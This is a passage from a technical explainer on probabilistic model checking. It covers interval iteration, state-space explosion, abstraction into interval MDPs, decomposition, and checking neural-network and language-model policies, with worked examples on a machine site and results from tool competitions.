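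Suppose the model of the machine uses one-second steps, and in each step the machine fails with probability one in a million and retires with the same probability. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the machine eventually fails with probability 1/2. Each round of value iteration raises the estimate of this probability by at most one millionth, and the stopping rule ends the computation after about 549,000 rounds, when the estimate is only 1/3. If the threshold is 40%, the program wrongly reports that the requirement holds.

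Interval iteration, which dates from 2014, adds a second calculation that approaches the answer from above. It starts at 1 for every state that the graph search has not settled and applies the same update. For the machine with daily steps, the bounds develop as follows:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 10 | 0.497 | 0.503 |

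The true value always lies between the two bounds, so the program can stop when they are close enough. It can stop earlier if it only needs to compare the probability with a threshold. Two rounds are enough to show that the probability is below 70%, because the upper bound is then 0.68. For the machine with one-second steps, the bounds after 549,000 rounds are 1/3 and 2/3, which shows that the calculation is far from finished. Narrowing the gap between them to a millionth of the lower bound takes about 7.3 million rounds.

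The upper bound can still fail to converge if the operators can also switch the machine off for a day, which leaves it in working order with certainty. The maximum then includes xₖ itself, so an upper bound of 1 never falls. Model checkers therefore find end components, which are sets of states that a scheduler can stay in forever, and merge each one into a single state before calculating upper bounds.

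Later variants reduce the extra work. Optimistic value iteration first runs the ordinary calculation, then guesses an upper bound slightly above the result and checks it. If the guess for the daily machine is 0.51, one update gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.51 = 0.506. This is below the guess, which proves that 0.51 is an upper bound.

Rounding errors can still make these bounds wrong, and a certificate that a separate program checks is one way to catch them.

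### Memory for the machine site

Interval iteration stores two values per state, which doubles the storage calculated earlier to about 17 gigabytes for fifteen machines and 18 terabytes for twenty. The transitions need additional storage. If each takes twelve bytes (eight for the probability and four for the number of the next state) and at most one machine can change on any day, the fifteen-machine site needs up to 206 gigabytes of transitions for each load level. If all fifteen can change on the same day, it needs about 420 terabytes.

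The program also has to remember which states it has already found. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports how much space this took in the 2023 edition of QComp, a series of comparisons between these tools. Storm packed each variable into as few bits as possible, while the original version of a tool called Momba used at least 16 bytes per variable. For fifteen machines with four conditions each, Storm's method would need about 4 gigabytes and Momba's about 258. Good engineering can greatly reduce memory use, but it does not stop the state-space explosion.

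### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram stores a function of the state as a graph. To look up a value, the program starts at the top and follows the branch for the condition of machine 1, then the branch for machine 2, and so on until it reaches the value. If the graph would be identical below two branches, the diagram stores that part only once.

Suppose the forty-machine site is unsafe when fewer than 35 machines are running. The diagram only has to count the machines out of service, up to six, so about 200 nodes can describe the unsafe states among all 1.2 × 10^24. The failure probabilities are much harder to compress because the machines differ in age and position, which gives almost every state its own probability. A diagram of these probabilities has few repeated parts that can be shared, and it can take up more space than a plain list.

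PRISM has one engine that stores both the transitions and the values as diagrams, and a hybrid engine that stores the transitions as diagrams but lists the values one by one. *Explicit Model Checking of Very Large MDP using Partitioning and Secondary Storage* (Hartmanns and Hermanns, 2015) reports tests of both on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. For a protocol in which eight participants use random steps to reach a common decision, the first engine analysed 195 million states in 50 minutes, using 0.4 gigabytes. For a wireless network protocol with 1.2 billion states, the first engine did not finish in 12 hours and the hybrid engine ran out of memory.

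The same engine also wrongly reported a probability of zero for every reachability question about a file-transfer protocol. In a safety check, this would have looked like a proof that the system could never reach an unsafe state.

### Partial exploration

A program can also leave most states unbuilt. It calculates a lower bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state by treating every unexplored state as safe, and an upper bound by treating them all as unsafe. The gap between the bounds is at most the highest probability, over all schedulers, that the system ever leaves the explored part.

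If the forty machines are reliable, many of them will rarely be out of order at once. Only about 274,000 states have at most three machines in a condition other than "working". If the probability of ever leaving this set within 100 days is one in a million, exploring these states is enough to check almost any practical threshold. If it is one in a hundred, the bounds may be too far apart to check a threshold of one in ten thousand. Allowing up to five machines to be in a condition other than "working" increases the number of states to about 168 million.

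The model checker PET uses simulated runs to decide which states to explore, but the bounds it returns are sound. Budde and colleagues report that PET is orders of magnitude faster than standard interval iteration on some models. It does poorly when the system keeps returning to all its states, as in protocols that restart after every round, because there is no large part PET can ignore. The site poses the same problem over a long horizon, since even an unlikely combination of failures will probably occur if the site runs long enough.

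### Disk storage

Disks hold much more than main memory, but reading scattered data from them is slow. In 2015, Hartmanns and Hermanns therefore extended mcsta to divide the states into blocks. It loads one block at a time, together with the values of the blocks it leads to, updates the block's values until they change little, and writes the results back to disk. Because mcsta reads and writes its files in order, it can also compress them, which reduced disk use by a factor of seven to ten.

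The largest model was a file-transfer protocol with a deadline and 3.5 billion states. mcsta built and analysed it on an ordinary computer in under eight hours, using at most 2 gigabytes of memory and 30 gigabytes of disk space. The values alone would have taken up 28.6 gigabytes. However, the analysis used the old stopping rule, which does not in general produce sound bounds.

The model also suited the method unusually well. Its blocks followed a clock and the number of the piece of data being sent, neither of which ever decreases, so the method rarely had to return to earlier blocks. But in the protocol with eight participants, values spread slowly back and forth through all the blocks. The disk method took 11.6 hours on that protocol's 168 million states, even though Hartmanns and Hermanns had loosened the stopping tolerance from one millionth to 2%. Every method they tried failed on a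 network protocol with 2.6 billion states. The disk method and PRISM's hybrid engine ran out of memory, and PRISM's other engine ran out of time.

### Removing states and shortening paths

State elimination removes a state from a Markov chain and replaces every path through it with a direct transition. In the earlier example, a working machine degrades with probability 0.1, and a degraded machine fails with probability 0.2 or returns to working with probability 0.8. After removing the degraded state, a working machine fails directly with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Its probability of staying working rises from 0.8 to 0.88, and it still retires with probability 0.1. The probability of eventual failure is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.1) = 1/6, as before.

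This saves memory if the removed state has few neighbours. Removing a state with 100 incoming and 100 outgoing transitions may create 10,000 direct transitions between its neighbours, so a model with fewer states can take up more memory.

*Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) uses the requirement to decide which steps to shorten. Suppose every alarm must eventually lead to a repair. An alarm followed by a repair is then equivalent to a repair alone, because both leave no alarm waiting for a repair. The program can therefore replace the two steps with one and give it their combined probability. If it can do this for every route into a state, it can remove that state. The probability of meeting this requirement stays exactly the same, although other probabilities may change.

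They compared their prototype with Storm 1.13.0 on six Markov chains, using at most four processor cores and 16 gibibytes of memory. The clearest gain was on a model of a circuit built from unreliable components. Shortcutting reduced the model from 18.8 million states to 7.9 million, and the total time fell from 1,055 to 493.5 seconds. With shortcutting switched off, their procedure took 1,065 seconds, so the gain came from shortcutting.

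Other results are less favourable to shortcutting. The largest reported speedup, a factor of 18, was on a contract-signing protocol, where the time fell from 6.74 to 0.37 seconds. But the same procedure without shortcutting took 0.34 seconds, so the improvement came from the way the procedure prepared the model for Storm. On a protocol for electing a leader, shortcutting removed 17 states but increased the number of transitions from 5,268 to 132,103, and Storm's share of the work took 0.24 seconds, compared with 0.038 without shortcutting.

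The method does not handle MDPs, which Matsumoto and colleagues leave to future work. The prototype also needs an explicit list of states as input, so it can speed up the analysis of a model that already fits on a computer but can't help with a site of forty machines.

### What the tool competitions measured

*The 2019 Comparison of Tools for the Analysis of Quantitative Formal Models*, by Hahn, Hartmanns and colleagues, describes the first QComp, held in 2019, which compared nine tools on 100 problems. Each problem consisted of a model, its parameters and a question. Ordinary Markov chains made up 18 of the problems, MDPs 36, and models with continuous or real time 46. Each tool had 30 minutes per problem on a standard desktop computer with 12 gigabytes of memory, and its answer had to be within 0.1% of the reference value.

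Four general-purpose model checkers supported 43 of the problems. With default settings, PRISM solved 39, Storm 37, mcsta 31 and ePMC 28. When the developers could choose settings for each problem, Storm solved all 43 and PRISM 41. The developers of PRISM and Storm had tried every engine beforehand to find the fastest, so ordinary users could not expect to match these results. The competition also included a small model designed to expose the flaw in the old stopping rule. Storm, mcsta and ePMC gave wrong answers for this model in their default settings, while PRISM stopped with an error message after 10,000 rounds.

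The 2020 edition used the same problems and computer but separated the tools' answers by the strength of their guarantees. In one category, tools had to use methods designed to guarantee a relative error of at most one millionth. In another, they could use the old stopping rule and had to come within 0.1%. The table shows how many problems each tool solved with default settings, according to Budde and colleagues. The two columns cover slightly different sets of problems because each includes only those that all the compared tools could handle.

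| Tool | Guaranteed error of one millionth (43 problems) | No guarantee, within 0.1% (41 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm, choosing its engine automatically | 42 | 41 |
| Storm, fixed engine | 36 | 36 |
| PRISM | 36 | 38 |
| mcsta | 33 | 30 |

On these problems, sound methods solved about as many cases as unsound ones, so there is little reason to give up the guarantee. Choosing the right engine made a bigger difference. Budde and colleagues detected only one wrong answer in the guaranteed category, and it came from Storm with a fixed engine. Only Storm entered the category for exact fractions.

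The 2023 edition concentrated on newer types of problem, but it also measured how long tools take to build the states. The tests ran on a computer with 16 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory, again with a limit of 30 minutes. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* reports that Storm's standard engine built 202 of 204 models. Storm's alternative engine, which first builds a decision diagram, completed 195 and ran out of memory on four. These results are better than they would be on an arbitrary set of models, because the organisers had already excluded 25 that no tool could build or support.

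All these comparisons used modest computers and short time limits. The benchmark runs on Storm's website also used only 8 or 12 gigabytes of memory and a 30-minute limit. These results are useful for comparing methods, but they don't measure the largest model that Storm or PRISM could handle on a big server. The developers had nominated the problems for the first two competitions, so a high success rate there is weak evidence of how the tools would perform on unfamiliar models.

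### Why there is no single size limit

The 2023 competition included stochastic games, which are MDPs with two decision-makers who pursue opposite goals. Seven combinations of tool and method each had 10 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per game. Only PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, solved a game with 17 million states, using decision diagrams and taking 111 seconds. Its decision-diagram engine ran out of time on a game with 75,002 states, less than a two-hundredth of the size, which only Tempest, an extension of Storm, solved, in 99 seconds. Ranking the tools by the largest game they solved would therefore put PRISM-games first without showing that it can fail on much smaller games.

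Computation time depends on the property being checked as well as on the model. In the 2015 experiments, PRISM, using decision diagrams, took 22 minutes to compute one probability for a network protocol with 133 million states. Computing the longest and shortest expected delivery times for the same protocol took more than ten hours.

Some large models are also less complex than their size suggests. Much of the 3.5-billion-state model repeats the same protocol at different times before its deadline, and the largest block that mcsta had to load contained only 4.8 million states. A model of the same size without a deadline clock could be far harder to check, as the failure on 2.6 billion states shows.

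A size limit is more meaningful for a site of dissimilar machines with no structure to exploit. The number of states quadruples with each added machine, so a computer with a thousand times as much memory can handle only about five more machines. If a server has just enough memory to store the fifteen-machine site, one with a thousand times as much could store a twenty-machine site. The forty-machine site has about a trillion times as many states as the twenty-machine one.

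## Shrinking the model: abstraction and decomposition

The forty-machine site has too many states to check by listing them. Abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one, built so that bounds proved on the smaller model also hold for the original. Decomposition splits the model into parts, checks each part and combines the results.

### Merging equivalent states

If machines 1 and 2 are of the same make and age, which of them has failed does not affect safety, so a model checker can merge the two states into one. The states must be grouped so that no group mixes safe and unsafe states and, for every action, all states in a group have the same total probability of moving into each group. The merged model then has exactly the same reachability probabilities as the original. The AI policy must also treat the machines alike, because a policy that always repairs machine 1 first makes the two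 states different again.

The program finds the groups by starting with two, the safe states and the unsafe states. It splits any group whose states have different probabilities of moving into some group, and repeats until no group needs splitting. This speeds up later calculations, but it requires the full list of states, so it doesn't help if that list is too long to build. A modeller who knows that the machines are interchangeable can write the small model directly, with the 12,341 cases mentioned earlier.

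The saving shrinks quickly as the machines become less alike. The site has about 3.1 million cases with two makes of twenty machines each, 6.7 billion with four makes of ten, and 97 trillion with eight makes of five.

Machines that are only similar can still be merged, but the model then gives bounds instead of an exact answer. If daily failure probabilities range from 0.001 to 0.0012, the modeller can treat all the machines as one type whose failure probability lies in that interval, which turns the model into an interval MDP. For a single machine over 100 days, this gives a failure probability between 9.5% and 11.3%. An interval MDP represents a family of ordinary MDPs, and *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives an algorithm that converges to a lower and an upper bound on each state's best value across the family.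 These bounds hold for the real site if it belongs to the family.

### Dividing a continuous space into cells

Temperatures, speeds and distances vary continuously, so a model that contains them has infinitely many states. The usual remedy is to divide the space into cells and treat each cell as one state.

Suppose one of the machines has a dust filter. Each day it collects between 0 and 1 kilogram of dust, with every amount equally likely, and each night the crew removes half of the dust in it. The filter clogs if it holds more than 1 kilogram. An engineer wants to know the probability that a clean filter clogs within two days.

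This case is simple enough to solve exactly. The filter can't clog on the first day. If it holds x kilograms that evening, it starts the second day with x/2 and clogs with probability x/2. On average x is 0.5, so the probability that the filter clogs by the end of the second day is 25%.

Now divide the range into a low cell, from 0 to 0.5 kilograms, and a high cell, from 0.5 to 1. A filter in the low cell starts the next day with at most 0.25 kilograms, so its chance of clogging that day is between 0 and 25%, depending on where in the cell it was. The same reasoning gives the other intervals:

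| Cell in the evening | Low next evening | High next evening | Clogged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25–50% | 50% | 0–25% |
| High | 0–25% | 50% | 25–50% |

The result is an interval MDP, which a program can solve by value iteration with one extra step. In this step, described in *IntervalMDP.jl* (Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2024), the program ranks the possible next states by their current values, gives each its minimum probability, and then assigns the remaining probability in order of rank. To get an upper bound on the probability of failure, it starts with the worst states.

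With one day left, the upper bounds are 25% for the low cell and 50% for the high one. With two days left, a filter in the low cell has a 25% chance of clogging at once, a 50% chance of moving to the high cell and a 25% chance of staying low. The upper bound is therefore 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 56.25%. The lower bound, which assigns the remaining probability to the safest states instead, is 12.5%.

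The upper bound is loose because it allows the filter to be at the top of its cell every evening, as if someone kept adding dust until it got there. Smaller cells leave less room for this:

| Cells | Possible transitions | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 75% |
| 2 | 6 | 12.5% | 56.25% |
| 10 | 90 | 22.5% | 32.25% |
| 100 | 7,650 | 24.75% | 25.75% |
| 1,000 | 751,500 | 24.97% | 25.08% |

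Using ten times as many cells makes the gap about a tenth as wide but creates about a hundred times as many transitions. The number of cells the engineer needs depends on the threshold. Fifteen cells are enough to prove that the probability is below 30%, while proving that it is below 25.1% takes about 750.

For realistic systems, even the intervals take effort to compute. The tool described in *IMPaCT* (2024) defines the lower probability of moving between two cells as the smallest value over all points in the starting cell, and the upper probability as the largest. It searches for both by numerical optimisation, by default with a variant of Nelder–Mead, a local search that can miss the true extreme. For correlated noise, it estimates the probabilities by random sampling. The resulting interval MDP may then not contain the real system, which would make its bounds unsound.

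For requirements without a time limit, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a version of interval iteration.

### How fast the grid grows

Each continuous quantity adds a dimension to the grid. With 100 cells along every axis, the numbers are as follows:

| Dimensions | Cells | Storage at one number per cell | Transitions if every cell can lead to every other |
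|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^6 | 8 megabytes | 10^12 |
| 6 | 10^12 | 8 terabytes | 10^24 |
| 12 | 10^24 | 8 trillion terabytes | 10^48 |

A robot arm with six joints has twelve dimensions, an angle and a speed for each joint. Its grid has almost as many cells as the forty-machine site has states.

The number of transitions can grow more slowly than the square of the number of cells, depending on how far random disturbances can carry the system in one step. Mathiesen and colleagues list the sizes of 35 interval MDPs, including models of a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, each at several resolutions. Doubling the number of cells multiplied the transitions by 3.9 for the pendulum with the strongest noise, but by only 2.3 to 2.5 for the cart and pole with the weakest noise, because each cell led to relatively few others.

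Faster hardware adds little resolution. On the largest of the 35 models, with 42,634 states and 48 million transitions, Mathiesen and colleagues report that PRISM took 1,235 seconds to calculate 200 steps, while their tool IntervalMDP.jl took 30 seconds on a graphics card, a speedup of 41. If computing time grows with the square of the number of cells, this speedup allows 6.4 times as many cells in the same time, which in six dimensions is only 36% more along each axis.

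Independence between the axes can save much more. If separate random disturbances affect the dust in a filter and the temperature of a motor, the probability of reaching a given dust level and temperature is the product of their two probabilities. *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) therefore introduces interval MDPs whose transition probabilities lie within products of intervals. For one starting cell in a six-dimensional grid, the program can store 100 intervals per axis, 600 in total, instead of up to 10^12, though it still has to go through all 10^12 starting cells.

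### What current tools achieve

The annual ARCH competition compares tools for continuous systems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest results for stochastic models; the abstracts in EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026) include no report on this category. Most tools in the category design a controller and guarantee a minimum probability that it meets the requirement. Checking a given policy uses the same calculation with only one action per cell.

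The table shows selected results. The times include building and solving the abstraction, and the last column gives the guarantee for the best starting cell.

| Tool | System | Dimensions | Cells | Time | Highest guaranteed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntervalMDP.jl | Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 2,500 | 21 seconds | 47.25% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 4,800 | 1 second | 99.98% |
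| IntervalMDP.jl | Building temperature | 4 | 1,225 | 0.2 seconds | 8.12% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Building temperature | 7 | 4,915,200 | 2.2 hours | below 0.00000001% |
| IntervalMDP.jl | Autonomous vehicle | 7 | 157,500 | 31 hours | 0% |
| IMPaCT | Automated anaesthesia | 3 | 2,541 | 66 seconds | not reported |
| IMPaCT | Autonomous vehicle, simplified | 3 | 7,938 | 52 minutes | not reported |
| SySCoRe | Building temperature | 4, reduced to 2 | 4 million | 40 seconds | 97.3% |
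| SySCoRe | Building temperature | 7, reduced to 2 | 9 million | 71 seconds | 97.3% |

The results for IntervalMDP.jl on the seven-dimensional building model show that a tool can process a large grid without proving anything useful. The abstraction took only 781 megabytes in product form, even though its 4.9 million cells and eight control inputs allow up to 190 trillion transitions. But the grid had only eight cells along five of its seven axes, and the gap between the lower and upper bounds exceeded 99.99 percentage points. A grid with 100 cells along every axis would have 10^14 cells.

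The 31-hour computation on the vehicle model failed for a different reason. The vehicle had to reach a target region, but no grid cell lay entirely inside that region, so the tool could never verify that the vehicle had arrived. Further computation on the same grid would not have helped. A grid aligned with the edges of the target avoids this problem.

IMPaCT stores the transitions of the simplified vehicle explicitly, in one table of lower probabilities and one of upper probabilities. Each table took up 7.4 gigabytes for fewer than 8,000 cells. Unlike general-purpose model checkers, IMPaCT also doesn't search the graph for states the system can never leave. On a package-delivery problem, designing one controller took 691 seconds, while designing another on the same grid of 625 cells took 20 seconds. Abate and colleagues attribute the slower time to the missing search.

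SySCoRe did much better on the building because it reduced the number of dimensions before creating the grid. The requirement is that one zone's temperature stay within 0.5 degrees of its target for six steps, and a model with two variables can approximate that temperature closely. The tool measures how much the two models differ and tightens the requirement by that amount. For example, if their temperatures never differ by more than 0.1 degrees, proving that the small model stays within 0.4 degrees of the target proves that the large one stays within 0.5. SySCoRe also allows for a small probability that the models differ by more than that.

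The tools can't be compared cleanly because they ran on different computers and, as Abate and colleagues note, the implementations use different equations for the seven-dimensional building. The reduction also depends on the requirement. Two variables would probably not be enough if all seven had to stay within narrow limits. Even SySCoRe took 53 minutes on the two-dimensional oscillator, mostly to approximate its nonlinear equations and measure the resulting error.

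The older tool StocHy first handled the anaesthesia and building benchmarks in 2019, but the 2025 competition has no new results for it. In published results, grids give useful bounds in two to four dimensions. In higher dimensions, they do so only if a smaller model can replace the system.

### Refining only where it matters

A uniform grid wastes cells on regions that hardly affect the answer. Adaptive refinement starts with a coarse grid, calculates upper and lower bounds, and splits only the cells that contribute most to the gap between them. It repeats this until the bounds are tight enough to decide whether the property holds, or until time or memory runs out.

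For the filter, ten equal cells give an upper bound of 32.25%. Splitting the lowest cell, where the clean filter starts, lowers the bound to 29.8%. Eleven cells are therefore enough to prove that the probability is below 30%, whereas the same proof with equal cells needs fifteen. Splitting the highest cell instead would only lower the bound to 32.1%. As in branch and bound, a poor choice of split wastes time, but the bound is still valid.

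Choosing good splits also takes time. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) reports that the best algorithms either produce small abstractions slowly or large ones quickly. It treats this as a basic limitation of the approach and turns to certificates, which don't require a finite abstraction. Adaptive refinement saves the most when the system spends its time in a small part of the space, or when only a few variables matter in most places. If fine detail matters everywhere, the adaptive grid ends up as large as the uniform one.

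### When the machines can be checked separately

Decomposition could reduce the number of states further, because forty models of one machine each have 160 states in total. This is part of why Dalrymple hopes to build world models from components. Whether decomposition works depends on how the components affect one another.

Suppose each machine on the site has its own repair crew and wears independently of the others, and the load is fixed. The site is unsafe if fewer than 35 of the forty machines are running. The analysis then has three steps:

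1. For each machine, use its four-state model to calculate the probability that it is out of service on each day.
2. For each day, add the machines one at a time to a table of the probabilities that 0, 1, 2 or more are out of service. The table never has more than 41 entries.
3. Add up, over all days, the probability that at least six machines are out of service.

If each machine has a 1% chance of being out of service on any given day, the chance that six or more are out on the same day is about 2.9 in a million. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within 100 days is therefore at most 0.029%, a bound simple enough to compute on a pocket calculator.

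Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance each day of a power surge that stops every machine for that day. Each machine's own probability of being out of service barely changes, from 1% to about 1.01%. But the probability that the site becomes unsafe within 100 days is now at least about 1%, roughly 35 times the earlier bound. An analyst who checked the machines one by one and multiplied the results would miss nearly all of the risk.

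Decomposition can still work when the machines share a cause of failure, if the analyst knows about it. The analyst can bound the probability of a surge separately, at 1%, and add the 0.029% for everything else. This is harder if the cause changes gradually, like the weather, and affects every machine to a different degree each day. The analyst can assume the worst weather throughout, which is sound but may be far too pessimistic, or include the weather in the model, which links the machines again.

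Shared repair crews cause a similar problem, because how long a machine is out of service depends on how many others are waiting. To check one machine alone, the modeller would have to leave open when the crew arrives. The worst-case scheduler then never sends a crew, so the bound is useless.

The simple calculation still applies if the site has at least five crews and sends one to each machine as soon as it fails. No machine then has to wait for a crew before a sixth machine is out of service, by which point the site is already unsafe. Until then, the site behaves exactly as if every machine had its own crew. With only two crews, a machine may have to wait as soon as three are out of service, long before the site is unsafe, so this argument does not justify the calculation.

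### Promises between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning turns arguments of this kind into a general method. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues published a rule for probabilistic systems in 2010. Consider a repair depot and a hall of ten machines. A simple form of the rule has two premises:

1. Whatever happens in the hall, the depot keeps a stated promise, such as answering every call within a day, with probability at least a.
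2. In every scenario in which the promise holds with probability at least a, the hall stays safe with probability at least g.

The depot and the hall together therefore stay safe with probability at least g. The model checker verifies the second premise on the hall's model, extended by a few states that record whether the depot has violated the property assumed of it. If the depot has a thousand states, the two checks involve a few million states instead of the billion in the combined model.

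Suppose the depot violates its guarantee with probability at most 0.1%. If, under every scheduler, the probability that the guarantee holds and the hall becomes unsafe is at most 0.5%, the combined system becomes unsafe with probability at most 0.6%.

The hard part is finding a promise that is strong enough to keep the hall safe but weak enough for the depot to fulfil. No depot can answer every call within a day if all ten machines fail at once, so the promise needs a condition, such as "if there are at most two calls a day". But whether the hall meets this condition depends on how quickly the depot repairs the machines, so the reasoning becomes circular. The analyst can often resolve this by following events in time, as with the five crews, but has to find a new argument for each system.

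In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) mention a method that generates the assumptions automatically but doesn't allow open choices in the combined model. They also point out that equivalence is harder to use for probabilistic components than one might expect, because two components may produce the same sequences of actions with the same probabilities when run alone, yet behave differently once each is combined with the same third component.

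### Components joined in sequence

Some systems run in stages, as when a robot crosses a series of rooms. The numbers of states in the stages then add instead of multiplying, and a solver can save work by analysing each type of stage only once. Storing the worst failure probability of each stage is not enough on its own, because the worst behaviour in one stage depends on the stages that follow.

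Suppose the site operates in phases and ends each phase either fresh or worn. The operators can run it in bursts or steadily, with these results for a phase that starts fresh:

| Load | Unsafe | Ends worn | Ends fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 2% | 8% | 90% |
| Steady | 1% | 29% | 70% |

In the last phase, bursts are the worst choice, with a failure probability of 2%. Suppose a site fails with probability 10% if it starts the last phase worn. In the phase before it, bursts lead to a total failure probability of 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or 4.6%. A steady load leads to 0.01 + 0.29 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.02, or 5.3%, so it is now worse than bursts.

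The solver therefore has to store every combination of exit probabilities that could be the worst. Kazuki Watanabe and colleagues have developed methods of this kind for MDPs joined in sequence. These methods calculate the trade-offs between each stage's exits, then combine the results without returning to the states inside the stages. If ten identical stages have a million states each, the solver analyses one million states instead of ten million.

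This works well when each stage has few exits. A robot may leave a room through one of two doors, but a phase on the fifteen-machine site can have 1.1 billion exits, one for each state it can end in, so the summary would be larger than the model. Joining components in sequence also does not reduce the exponential growth caused by components running in parallel.

### Using knowledge of which states are safer

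Engineers often know that one state is at least as safe as another. Cleaveland and colleagues use this knowledge to remove open choices from a model. Their main example is a car that approaches an obstacle and brakes when a neural network detects it. They divide distance and speed into cells. Each cell contains many combinations of the two, so the car may move from it into any of several others. The abstraction leaves the next cell as an open choice, and such choices make the model slow to check.

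They assume "monotonic safety", which here means that being further from the obstacle, or driving more slowly, never lowers the chance of stopping in time. If the car could move into either of two cells and one is at least as safe as the other, the program deletes the transition to the safer one. Under the assumption, this doesn't change the lowest probability of staying safe, because a worst-case scheduler that chose the deleted transition could choose the remaining one without raising that probability. The proof also requires every run of the system to end, as it does when the car stops or crashes.

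Deleting these transitions made PRISM about ten times faster on the braking model. It made PRISM up to a hundred times faster on a second example, in which a controller keeps several water tanks from overflowing or running dry. Some of the original models had taken PRISM more than an hour. The safety probabilities stayed close to those of the full abstractions. In a driving simulator, 20 of 300 runs ended in a crash, and the simplified braking models gave lower safety probabilities for this scenario than the simulations did.

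However, the assumption is not strictly true for either system. The neural network detects the obstacle more reliably at short range, so starting closer can be safer. In one small example, a car travelling at 11 metres per second has a 31.5% chance of stopping in time from 13 metres away, but only a 29.6% chance from 14 metres.

Cleaveland and colleagues measured the effect of such exceptions in models small enough for them to try every scheduler. For the braking system, the true minimum probability of staying safe was 98.6%, but the simplified model gave 99.0%. For a single water tank, the figures were 26.1% and 30.3%. In the braking model, 15 of the 17 comparisons used to delete transitions held under every scheduler. The two exceptions lowered the calculated collision risk from 1.4% to 1.0%, so the system would have wrongly passed a requirement that the risk be at most 1.2%.

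The simplified model therefore gives a sound bound only if someone proves the assumption, and Cleaveland and colleagues know of no efficient general way to do that. On the machine site, heavy load might sometimes be safer than normal load. A worn machine that fails early under heavy load, while a crew is free, may return to service in good condition. Under normal load, the same machine might last until a day when every crew is busy. The verifier would therefore have to prove that heavy load is never safer before fixing the load at "heavy" and removing the open choice.

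## Policies and world models that contain neural networks

The policies and world models so far have mostly been rules an engineer could write down. A developer of an advanced AI system would probably train a neural network as the policy, and might train another as the world model. If only the policy is a network, the verifier can still read every transition probability from the model. If the transition rule is itself a network, the verifier may be able to sample the next state but not bound the probability of any particular outcome.

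### Querying the policy in every state

A verifier can check a neural policy without looking inside the network. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build the Markov chain that the policy produces:

1. Run the network on the initial state and record the probability it gives to each action.
2. For each action with a probability above zero, look up the possible next states in the world model.
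3. Repeat this for every new state until no more appear, then pass the chain to Storm.

If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

sum over all a of π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Suppose a policy services a degraded machine with probability 0.7 and leaves it running with probability 0.3. If the machine fails that day with probability 0.01 when serviced and 0.2 otherwise, the chain's failure probability for that day is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 6.7%. If the load has not been fixed, the same procedure gives an MDP instead of a chain.

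The number of layers and neurons affects only the time per query, but the verifier needs a query for every reachable state. On a simplified climbing game with 40,960 states, building and checking the chain took 1,313 seconds. Storm needed 0.4 seconds for the game's entire MDP without the network, so almost all the time went into building the chain. In all four of Gross and Spieker's tests, the chain had as many states as the full MDP, because a policy that acts at random can reach almost any state.

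An earlier tool, COOL-MC, saves time by following only the policy's most likely action in each state. This reduced the climbing game to 8,192 states and the checking time to 146 seconds, but it gave a collision probability of 0 when the true value was 1. Presumably the policy occasionally makes a bad move, and with no time limit one of these moves eventually causes a collision. The result is exact only if the deployed policy always takes its most likely action.

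*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extended COOL-MC to language models. For each state, the program sends the model a prompt describing the state and parses the action from the reply. The table compares the time per state in both studies.

| Policy | Task | States | Total time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Climbing game | 40,960 | 1,313 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
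| Small network | Avoiding two moving obstacles | 15,625 | 1,325 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Trading shares | 691 | 678 seconds | 1 second |
| Gemma 3n | Crossing a frozen lake | 17 | 3 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | Crossing a frozen lake | 17 | 15,276 seconds | 15 minutes |

DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest of the five language models tested but the slowest on the lake task, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the trading task, it exceeded the five-hour limit. Querying a model once for each of the 1.1 billion states of the fifteen-machine site would take more than a year at 0.03 seconds per query, and about 34 years at one second per query. The queries are independent, so a developer could spread them over many processors.

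The language-model results also apply only to deterministic, memoryless policies. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. The guarantee therefore covers the model together with that seed, the prompt template and the parser. In practice, the memoryless requirement rules out an AI agent that keeps a record of its conversation.

### Bounding a network over a region

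If the state includes continuous quantities such as temperature, the verifier can't query every state, so it must determine what the network does across a whole region. Most methods for this apply to ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a network measures how far a machine's temperature is from its target. The input x lies between −1 and 1. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

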